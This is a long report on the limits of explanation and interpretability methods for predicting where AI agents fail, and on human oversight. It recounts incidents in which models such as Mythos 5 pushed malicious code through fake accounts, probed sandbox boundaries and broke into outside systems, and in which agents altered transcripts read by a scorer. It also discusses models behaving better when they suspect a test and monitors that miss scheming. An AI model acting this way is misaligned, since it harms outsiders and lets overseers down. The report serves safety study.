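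Edited replays provided the best evidence for the roles of mixed signs and momentum. Some of the transcripts showed the lack of a permitted solution, and Anthropic tested its role by giving the internal research model a way to end the task without penalty. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Without that option, it responded even to unambiguous evidence that a system was real by looking for another target. The activation readings did not identify any of the three conditions.

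The exact conditions under which agents fail are still uncertain. AISI found that agents sometimes took unsanctioned actions even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise as intended, so failure does not always require a blocked task. The three conditions also do not make an agent fail every time. Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs at AISI. No experiment varied all three conditions together to show how much each one contributes.

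### Reproducing the failures in simulation

Anthropic had not anticipated these failures in its tests before release. It had never run a security exercise that both gave mixed signs about whether the environment was real and had no permitted solution. The explanation methods identified this combination only after the incidents had produced transcripts to edit. The description could then guide new tests, and both organisations built simulated exercises with similar conditions.

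| Model | Anthropic: runs with a severely harmful action | AISI: runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 was the worst of these models in both tests, but the newer models' rates differ greatly between the two, partly because Anthropic also counted actions such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. The rates also depend on the scenarios and on the auditor, the language model that runs the simulation. Anthropic's auditor actively tried to draw out misbehaviour. These percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often the models fail in deployment.

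A more basic doubt is whether the results transfer. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model appeared to believe, correctly, that either the environment or the people in it were fake, so it was not acting on a factual mistake. Anthropic also does not know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions arise together in ordinary use. AISI nevertheless recommends treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because the incidents show that models also claim a situation is fake when it is real.

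In AISI's test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly held back because they judged an attack to be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly cited practical obstacles as their reason for stopping, such as failing to register an account. These two models might have attacked more often if they had faced fewer obstacles.

The problem may extend beyond security exercises. Anthropic built programming and data-engineering tasks that a model could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to probe or cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

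### Why newer models did better

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested.

Anthropic's September assessment contains some direct evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. Before releasing Mythos 5, the company trained a version of it on a few tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, rewarding the model for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the released version, a decision it now calls a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a checkpoint in the middle of the original run, using a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about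 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Because both models started from the same checkpoint, this is better evidence than a comparison between different generations of model.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, though they do not rule out better training as a reason for better behaviour. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. In replays of the original incident, Opus 5.5 sometimes reasoned that it was being tested, and models that did so generally held back. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well when it doesn't suspect one.

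Anthropic's training experiment does not settle the question, because tasks that reward a model for accepting failure resemble the tests used to measure biased reasoning. A model trained on them may learn to recognise such tests as well as to behave better in them.

Changing the activations of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could show how much of their good behaviour depends on suspecting a test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios but suspected a test in more than 80% of them. Researchers identified directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion, then steered the model away from them. It mentioned tests less often, and steering away from some directions made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of cases. Steering in random directions had neither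 effect.

### The OpenAI investigation

In another incident that July, agents in a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had fewer methods available than the investigators of the Claude incidents. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and the contents of a message board the agents had used.

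Their report does not appear to use readings of the model's internals. Henry searched its 91 pages for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them, and reports the same for OpenAI's own 51-page account. METR also could not query the main model involved, so it could not question the model or replay edited transcripts with it, as Anthropic and AISI had done with Mythos 5.

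The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents believed a scorer would read them and had researched ways to alter them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out alterations that were better hidden.

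## What can explanations not reveal about untested situations?

Investigators identified the conditions behind the Claude incidents only afterwards. Better tools might have revealed those conditions sooner, because current tools miss much of what goes on inside a model. But no tool could remove every obstacle, because evidence from familiar situations can fit several predictions about an unfamiliar one. Researchers can sometimes prove that no analysis of that evidence will show which prediction is right.

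### Different goals that fit the same training

An agent can do well in training while pursuing the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents did. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a similar ambiguity affects attempts to train an AI system to answer questions honestly. They define an honest answer as the one the system itself considers most probable. Developers usually cannot see what the system considers probable, so they reward answers that an evaluator judges correct.

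Suppose the system has to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. The training examples are simple enough that the engineer is always right. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies get full marks in training, but they give different answers when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

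The main theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method does not favour any one of the systems that perform optimally in training. Training may then produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, imitating them earns more reward than honesty, so every fully capable system will simulate the evaluator.

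Friedl and colleagues make some simplifications that help the developers, such as assuming that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. The most doubtful assumption is that the training method favours no outcome over another, since real methods do favour some outcomes. In the transformers trained on bracket strings, depth and weight decay strongly influenced which of two rules a model learned. The theorem also gives no probability that training will go wrong, so it does not rule out methods that happen to favour honesty.

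It also covers only feedback on the system's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could base feedback on a model's internals, but they offer no method. Such a method would have to distinguish the system's own estimate from its estimate of what the evaluator believes, and a capable system may represent both.

### Predicting choices when the goal is known

Even an analyst who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its choices from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to achieve as many good outcomes as possible. It knows exactly how well each treatment works for its usual patients, 40% of whom have good blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure.

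| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients with a good outcome | 40% | 60% |
| Usual patients with good blood pressure and a good outcome | 20% | 40% |
| Possible rate of good outcomes with the second drug | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |

The ranges in the last row are wide because nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond if they had good blood pressure. The AI could believe that none of them would do well, or that all of them would, so it could prefer either treatment. We could not tell which from more records of its usual work.

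Bellot and colleagues prove when an analyst can rule out a choice. In this example, the lowest possible rate for one treatment must exceed the highest possible rate for the other. If 90% of the usual patients had good blood pressure, and each treatment's success rate among them stayed the same, the ranges would be 45% to 55% for A and 90% to 100% for B. An analyst could then be sure that the AI would choose B. How well an analyst can predict an agent's choices in a new situation from its past behaviour therefore depends partly on how common the new conditions already were.

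These are limits in principle on what evidence from behaviour can show. Internals can provide further evidence, and in the bracket experiments attention heads indicated which rule many of the models would follow. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether internals settle the question for a particular agent.

### When the shortest prediction is a run

An agent's behaviour also depends on its environment. After each action, a website or file system returns information that may not be represented anywhere in the agent, and the agent's next action depends on that information. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay from November 2022, argues that studying a model's internals closely may therefore be a poor way to predict what an advanced agent will do.

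The essay compares large neural networks to biological systems, many of which are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their future state without working through all the steps in between. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead, but ecologists may have no shortcut for predicting which tree will fill a gap in a forest. If advanced agents are more like forests than planets, the most efficient way to predict what one will do in an environment is to run it there. Ecologists can often explain a change in hindsight without being able to predict the next one. The record of explanation methods so far would also fit this pattern.

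The essay argues by analogy and does not prove that any AI agent is irreducible. Researchers can read every number in a neural network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. The essay acknowledges this difference but argues that better access does not make the system less complex.

A stronger reply is that predictions can be useful without being detailed. Ecologists can roughly predict a forest's mix of species. One reader of the essay pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess program, without running it, but anyone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Predicting where an agent will fail is similarly coarse. The researchers who read an agent's decision tree did not have to work out each step to expect that the agent would get stuck when they moved the goal. According to the essay, coarse predictions can hold in new situations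 but are likely to be narrow in scope.

### What a competent agent must have learned

There is also a mathematical reason to expect some recoverable structure in capable agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can see the full state of an environment with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. They give it goals that consist of up to n steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that for every goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If p is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can estimate p from the agent's choices with an error of at most

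√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer does this by offering the agent bets. For example, suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes. The agent must push it 100 times, but first it must choose between two goals, "the door opens at most k times" and "the door opens more than k times". A perfect agent picks "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onwards. From the point where the agent switches, the observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is about 0.3, although the agent never states a probability.

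Richens and colleagues ran an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers still recovered a model of the environment with a low average error, and this error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Later work relaxes the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they can only partly observe. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) reports a proof that an agent must retain useful predictive information to perform well on average across suitable tasks.

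However, these results guarantee little about rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 when p is 0.3. When p is 0.001, the error can be 0.0047, nearly five times p, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about an event that happens one time in a thousand. The results also do not cover anything that the tasks do not require. A thermostat can keep a room warm without predicting anything, and Nayebi points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states that its goals never test.

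The theorem is only a partial reply to the irreducibility argument. It shows that a competent agent's behaviour encodes how its environment works, but it doesn't show how the agent uses that information. In the theorem, the observer also chooses the agent's goals, whereas the difficulty in deployment is often that nobody knows which goal the agent is pursuing. For example, a CoinRun agent with a perfect model of the game could still run past the coin.

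### When a search finds nothing

An analyst who finds signs of a fault inside a model can check them, for instance by editing the input and running the model again. If the analyst finds no signs, there is nothing to check, and the result is reassuring only if the tool would probably have detected a fault. Suppose one model in ten has a certain hidden fault, and a tool detects it in 60% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. After a clean result, the chance that a model has the fault falls from 10% to 4.5%. If the tool detected only 20% of faulty models, the chance would fall only to 8.6%.

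Nobody knows how often explanation methods detect natural faults, because researchers usually test the methods on planted ones. Even on planted quirks, the accuracy of activation oracles depended heavily on how researchers had trained the quirks into the models.

Finding no problems is therefore weak support for broad safety claims. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models could let developers block all jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) systematically, instead of finding each one by trial and error. To be sure that none remained, developers would need to know that they had missed nothing relevant.

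Current tools are far from this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by a Google DeepMind team in December 2025, notes that sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant error, and that this error shows no sign of disappearing. Another problem is self-repair. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, so a component can matter even if disabling it changes nothing.

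A reader's comment on the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that part of the problem will remain even as tools improve. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model undermines the answer, which the commenter considers impossible for a human.

Tests of behaviour have the same weakness, since a thousand successful runs do not prove that the next will succeed. Examining internals is therefore best used as one source of evidence among several. A second clean result, from a tool with the same error rates as the first, lowers the chance of a fault from 4.5% to 1.9% if the tools' errors are independent, but does not lower it if they make exactly the same errors. A reading of internals is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the other checks. Anthropic, for example, suppressed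 Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion of being tested and found misbehaviour that ordinary scenarios had missed.

### Readings that mislead

An analyst may also misread a model's internals. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict the next symbol in strings with several types of bracket, such as "[()]". They trained two-layer models to at least 97% accuracy, and the attention patterns typically differed from what a person would expect, which is attention to the last unclosed bracket. Earlier researchers had found patterns of the expected kind.

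They also proved why the expected pattern is unnecessary. Adding a matched pair such as "()" in the middle of a string does not change what may come next, so the effects of its two brackets have to cancel out. Let s(x, q) be the score that determines how much attention position q pays to bracket x. Under some technical assumptions, a two-layer model can predict perfectly at any length only if, for every matched pair and any two closing brackets q and r,

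s(open, q) − s(close, q) = s(open, r) − s(close, r)

Many attention patterns satisfy this equation, including one that spreads attention evenly over the string and so reveals nothing about the string's structure. An analyst who saw only this pattern might wrongly conclude that the model had not learned to match brackets.

Patterns that look meaningful can also mislead. In the experiments on counting and nesting rules, one analysis found that some heads that seemed to track violations of the nesting rule actually hindered it. Wen and colleagues criticise methods that examine one component at a time. The balance condition involves several parts of the network together, and models that came closer to satisfying it generalised better. Training models to satisfy it also improved their predictions on longer strings.

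Probes can fail for much the same reason as agents. A probe may learn any property that happened to coincide with failure in the examples it learned from. The probe for price questions did much worse when the currency format changed, as did a probe for robot failures when the camera shook.

Google DeepMind's team expected probes built on a few readable sparse-autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this prediction was largely wrong. However, no theorem rules out a robust predictor based on a model's internals. Counterfactual simulation, which relies on a known mechanism, stayed almost perfect on unfamiliar names. The problem therefore seems to come from the limits of current tools and from how few mechanisms researchers understand.

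### Pragmatic and ambitious research

The DeepMind team responded to such disappointments by dropping its goal of reverse-engineering neural networks almost completely. It now chooses problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI, starts with the simplest method that might work, and measures progress on "proxy tasks". These are tests that researchers can run on today's models, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

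Nanda (2025) writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, but learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. The team learned more by testing them on practical tasks. Autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept that researchers could already name. The best method for suppressing Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested used the difference in activations between just two prompts.

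Proxy tasks also have a weakness, which the team acknowledges. A lie detector that flags a lie only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a careful deception. A proxy task tests a method only in situations its designers thought of, so much of the problem of untested situations remains.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, argues for continued ambitious interpretability work partly because people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. It compares working without that understanding to fixing software by changing settings until the fault disappears.

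The essay cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Newer circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they come from small models trained specially to be interpretable. The essay also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that researchers can devise.

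Another comment on the essay adds an argument for ambitious work. If developers train a model against a simple signal from its internals, they may teach it to hide whatever the signal detects. The internal feedback that Friedl and colleagues propose would carry this risk. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and could let developers correct the cause instead of suppressing the signal.

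The two programmes differ less than their names suggest, since the DeepMind team regards ambitious work as one bet among several and says researchers should judge it by practical results. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, so this standard could screen out the work that matters most. If ambitious research succeeded, it could show which of several goals an agent had learned, which behaviour in training may not reveal. It would still not show what the agent will encounter after deployment.

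## Do explanations help people judge when an agent will fail?

An accurate explanation can still mislead its reader. The CoinRun attributions, for example, would have misled anyone predicting how the agent would respond to a moved coin. An explanation covers a few decisions or situations, and people guess the rest from what they have just seen or from what they would do themselves. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give it to people and measure their judgements.

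### Appropriate reliance

Explanations are usually meant to produce appropriate reliance, which means that people accept an AI system's output when it is right and override it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that an explanation can be wrong even when the output is right, and right even when the output is wrong.

A single score for appropriate reliance can be misleading, because it can rise while the supervisor catches fewer errors. Suppose an agent is right in 80 cases out of 100, and its supervisor accepts 85% of its decisions whether they are right or wrong. The supervisor handles 71 cases correctly, accepting 68 right decisions and rejecting 3 wrong ones. If an explanation raises acceptance to 95% for both right and wrong decisions, the supervisor handles 77 cases correctly, accepting 76 right decisions and rejecting 1 wrong one.

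*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in an experiment on AI advice. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, so there was no sign that explanations helped them spot errors.

### Picking the moments that matter

Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so in 2018 two teams proposed showing people only the situations where the choice of action matters most. Both used the agent's action values. The value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the gap between the best and worst values:

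I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) instead compare the best value with the average. They call a state critical if the difference exceeds a threshold. The values below are for an imaginary car with four possible actions.

| Situation | Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
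| Empty road | 10, 9, 9, 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Pedestrian ahead | 10, 2, 0, 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Cliff on one side | 10, 10, 10, −10 | 20 | 5 |

HIGHLIGHTS would rank the cliff first, even though three of the four actions there are safe. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness, noting that when many actions are available, the worst may be one the agent would never consider.

The program ran an agent through 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man, kept the five most important states and showed each in a clip of 40 steps. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. With these clips, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high as with random clips and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of a game. A second version, tested on 48 people, avoided showing similar moments. It helped them tell the two weakest agents apart, often because one clip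 showed the weaker agent being caught by a ghost.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had chosen well. In one comparison, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a short summary has left out, so they may think they have seen enough.

Huang and colleagues tested critical states on 60 people, using two policies for driving on a simulated highway. The policies crashed about equally often, once in 700 steps and once in 640, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. People saw ten critical states from each policy, ten random states or a one-minute video. They then said whether they would take control in various situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from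 the better one. They were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy, so seeing critical states increased their trust in both policies as well as helping them distinguish between the two.

### Errors the agent does not know about

Both methods rely on the agent's own estimates of what matters. Suppose the imaginary car has never learned that people sometimes cross the road away from a crossing. It might value its actions at 10, 9, 9 and 8 with a pedestrian in front of it, just as it would on an empty road. Neither method would pick out the scene, although the car could kill someone there. Amir and Amir expect this problem to be worst for poorly trained agents, which also most need checking.

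Huang and colleagues hope that people who are shown an agent's critical states will notice which ones are missing. For example, a passenger who sees that a self-driving car treats red lights and crossings as critical, but never a pedestrian elsewhere, should be ready to take over when one appears. The researchers tested this in the video game Pong with 72 people, some of whom saw a set of critical states that omitted balls arriving from above. Trust ratings were no lower than for a complete set, and people showed only a weak tendency to take control more often. Ratings did fall sharply when the set showed the agent making a wrong move.

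A summary is also limited to situations the agent has encountered. Clips from ordinary CoinRun levels would never show a moved coin, no matter how they were chosen.

### Showing behaviour in unfamiliar situations

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) tried to fill this gap in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*. They paused the agent partway through a run and had a second program, the exploration policy, steer it somewhere it would not normally go. The agent then took over again, and people watched videos of what it did. Because the exploration policy used only legal moves, the agent could reach every situation in the videos.

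The method was tested in a simple grid of four connected rooms. During training the agent started in one room, and it usually failed when it started in another. Each participant watched ten videos and answered ten questions. In the first task, participants picked which of three videos showed what the agent would do from the new room. In the second, they predicted whether it would reach its goal.

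| Videos shown | Picked the right behaviour | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Unfamiliar situations | 36.4% | 69.0% |

Each group had 10 people for the first task and 17 to 21 for the second. Guessing would give 33.3% on the first task, and people who saw only familiar situations did far worse. After watching ten successful runs, they may have expected the agent to always succeed, which was one of the wrong options. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. Videos of unfamiliar situations seem to have corrected that assumption, but people who saw them still did only about as well as guessing.

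On the second task, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Each of the two agents in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, more than any group did.

The participants were online workers with little time to study the agent, so developers might do better. But the conditions were otherwise favourable, because the researchers had hand-coded an exploration policy that could reach the whole grid. This would be hard to do for a robot or a web-browsing agent.

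### More acceptance, right or wrong

Researchers have studied over-reliance (accepting wrong output) most thoroughly with AI systems that advise on single decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier experiments had usually paired people with an AI that was much more accurate than they were. In those conditions, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often improves their results, even if they learn nothing about when the AI is wrong.

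Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and stated confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people judging beer reviews alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. When people saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, their accuracy rose to 89%. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, it was 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it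 was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious enough to make people more cautious.

They also tried showing people the case against the recommendation whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

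People may do better to look at the underlying evidence than at an AI's explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the explanations tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence tended to report relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to check the evidence.

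### Checking an agent's work

The record of an agent's actions is much longer than a highlighted review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

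The second study compared three formats for summarising the agent's work. People rejected 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is uncertain. But participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers help explain why the flowchart did badly. They often wrote that the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the overall process while hiding mistakes in individual steps.

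In the third study, a new display linked the list of requirements to the agent's full record. Participants took 230 seconds on average to find errors, compared with 271 using the ordinary display. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 of 48 using the ordinary display. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the whole gain in accuracy came from accepting two more right answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

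Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the design contributed to this false confidence. It marked each requirement the agent had recorded as met with a green tick, even if the record was wrong, and a column of ticks may have been reassuring in itself.

Programmers face a similar problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) set up an experiment with both defects that the supplied tests would expose and silent defects that they would miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a 36-person study of this kind, in which people were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

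### An explainer that missed a false reading

Some developers add a second language model that explains an agent's actions to a human operator as they happen. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) audited such an explainer for an agent that tracked German electricity demand and adjusted generation. At each step, the explainer received the agent's previous and current demand estimates, the latest reading, a forecast and the chosen action, then wrote a one-sentence explanation.

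For ten steps, the researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings. The agent gave some weight to its earlier estimate, so the shift in its belief reached only 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. The researchers had three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini, explain the agent's actions. None of the 30 explanations called the reading suspicious or recommended checking it. At the last step, GPT-4o cited the false figure and described the agent's action as "a routine response". This accurately described what the agent believed, but it would have given an operator no reason to doubt the reading.

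The audit doesn't establish that such explainers generally miss false data. Raval and colleagues tested only one size of error, about 1.5 times the agent's normal forecasting error of 403 megawatts. They did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. If an alarm would have missed it too, the error may have been too small for any reasonable monitor to detect. The explainer also received only one step at a time, and its instructions were to focus on practical implications and "not the math".

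In a second test, the explainers justified 80% to 95% of actions that pointed the wrong way when the agent's own planner had a better option. But Raval and colleagues asked the explainers why the agent had chosen the action, which invites a justification. They did not try a neutral question or test any remedy. They also included no human operators, so we don't know whether these explanations would have misled anyone.

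### Which formats helped

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared four explanation formats. The study used four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each trained for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of an agent's behaviour and chose its goal from these four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each format received 400 answers. The table counts "confident" and "very confident" answers together.

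| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Attribution map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but the sentence barely helped them identify the agent's goal. With the attribution map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Much of the reward forecast's success came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, because the forecast included negative rewards only for that agent. Even with the video, people were wrong in almost half of cases, and they did worse when two goals led to similar play.

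Letting people experiment with an agent's observations may also help. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that explains an agent's action in words and lets users edit what the agent observed to see whether its action changes. Developers found 20.9% more faults and limitations with it than with a baseline tool. But only seven developers took part, and the written explanations, rather than the editing, may account for some of the gain.

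The explanation formats that improved people's judgements mostly showed them what the agent does, through well-chosen clips or videos of similar situations. Highlighted words and tidier records of an agent's work mainly made people more willing to accept its output or more confident in their own judgement. The successful formats helped people choose the better of two agents or identify a goal from a list of four, which is easier than predicting where an agent will fail. When Frost and colleagues asked people to predict where an agent would fail in unfamiliar rooms, no format gave a clear advantage.

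## How should this evidence change how much an agent is allowed to do alone?

People cannot yet predict reliably where an agent will fail, even with good explanations, but organisations still have to decide which of its actions someone should review. Reviewing every action can cost more than it saves, and reviewing none can be dangerous. A simple rule compares the two costs. Let the agent act unreviewed if

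p × L < c

where p is the probability that the action fails, L is the loss if it does and c is the cost of a review. The rule assumes that a review always catches the failure.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. A review takes $5 of a clerk's time and a wrong payment costs $2,000, so review is worthwhile when the failure rate is above a limit of 5/2,000 = 0.25%. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a failure region, such as invoices in a foreign currency, which would make up 5% of its payments. For simplicity, assume the agent gets every payment in that region wrong and all others right. The expected failure rate is then 10% × 5% = 0.5%, twice the limit, so the clerk should review every payment.

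If reviewers catch only a share r of failures, the limit rises to c/(r × L). In the third study of the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, and at that rate the limit would be 0.46%. The limit is higher only because review is less useful. If the agent definitely had the region, missed errors would still cost about $46 per payment on average, and the company would probably do better not to use the agent for this work.

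### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an analyst examines the agent's internals with a tool that flags 60% of agents with such a region and 5% of agents without one. As in the earlier example of a hidden fault, a clean result lowers the chance of a region from 10% to 4.5%. The expected failure rate falls to 4.5% × 5% = 0.22%, just below the limit. The table also includes a weaker tool with the same false-alarm rate.

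| Share of faulty agents the tool catches | Result | Chance of a region | Expected failure rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | none | 10% | 0.50% | review |
| 60% | clean | 4.5% | 0.22% | act alone |
| 60% | flagged | 57% | 2.9% | review |
| 30% | clean | 7.6% | 0.38% | review |
| 30% | flagged | 40% | 2.0% | review |

A clean result can justify reducing the clerk's review only if the tool catches at least 55% of faulty agents. Below that, the clerk reviews everything whatever the tool finds, so the tool saves nothing.

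Even the better tool saves little. Reviewing 1,000 payments costs $5,000. If the company reviews only flagged agents' payments, reviews and failures together cost $4,525 on average. A perfect tool would reduce this to $500.

The detection rate is also hard to estimate precisely. If the company tried the tool on 20 agents with known regions and it caught 12, the 95% uncertainty range would run from 36% to 81%, which includes rates that would reverse the decision. If the tool caught 60% of agents, the company would need to test about 370 of them to show that the true rate is above 55%.

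### Measuring the check on the right cases

More test cases will not help if they don't resemble the faults the tool has to find. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) shows how much this matters. It assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of the Mythos 5 model in the summer's incidents, might do serious harm while working inside the company. One safeguard is a monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.6, that reads the transcripts of agents at work. Anthropic measured how often the monitor flagged transcripts from different sets.

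| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Artificial examples of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Hidden side tasks that Mythos Preview completed | 93% |
| A difficult public benchmark | 87% |
| The same benchmark after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | 63% |
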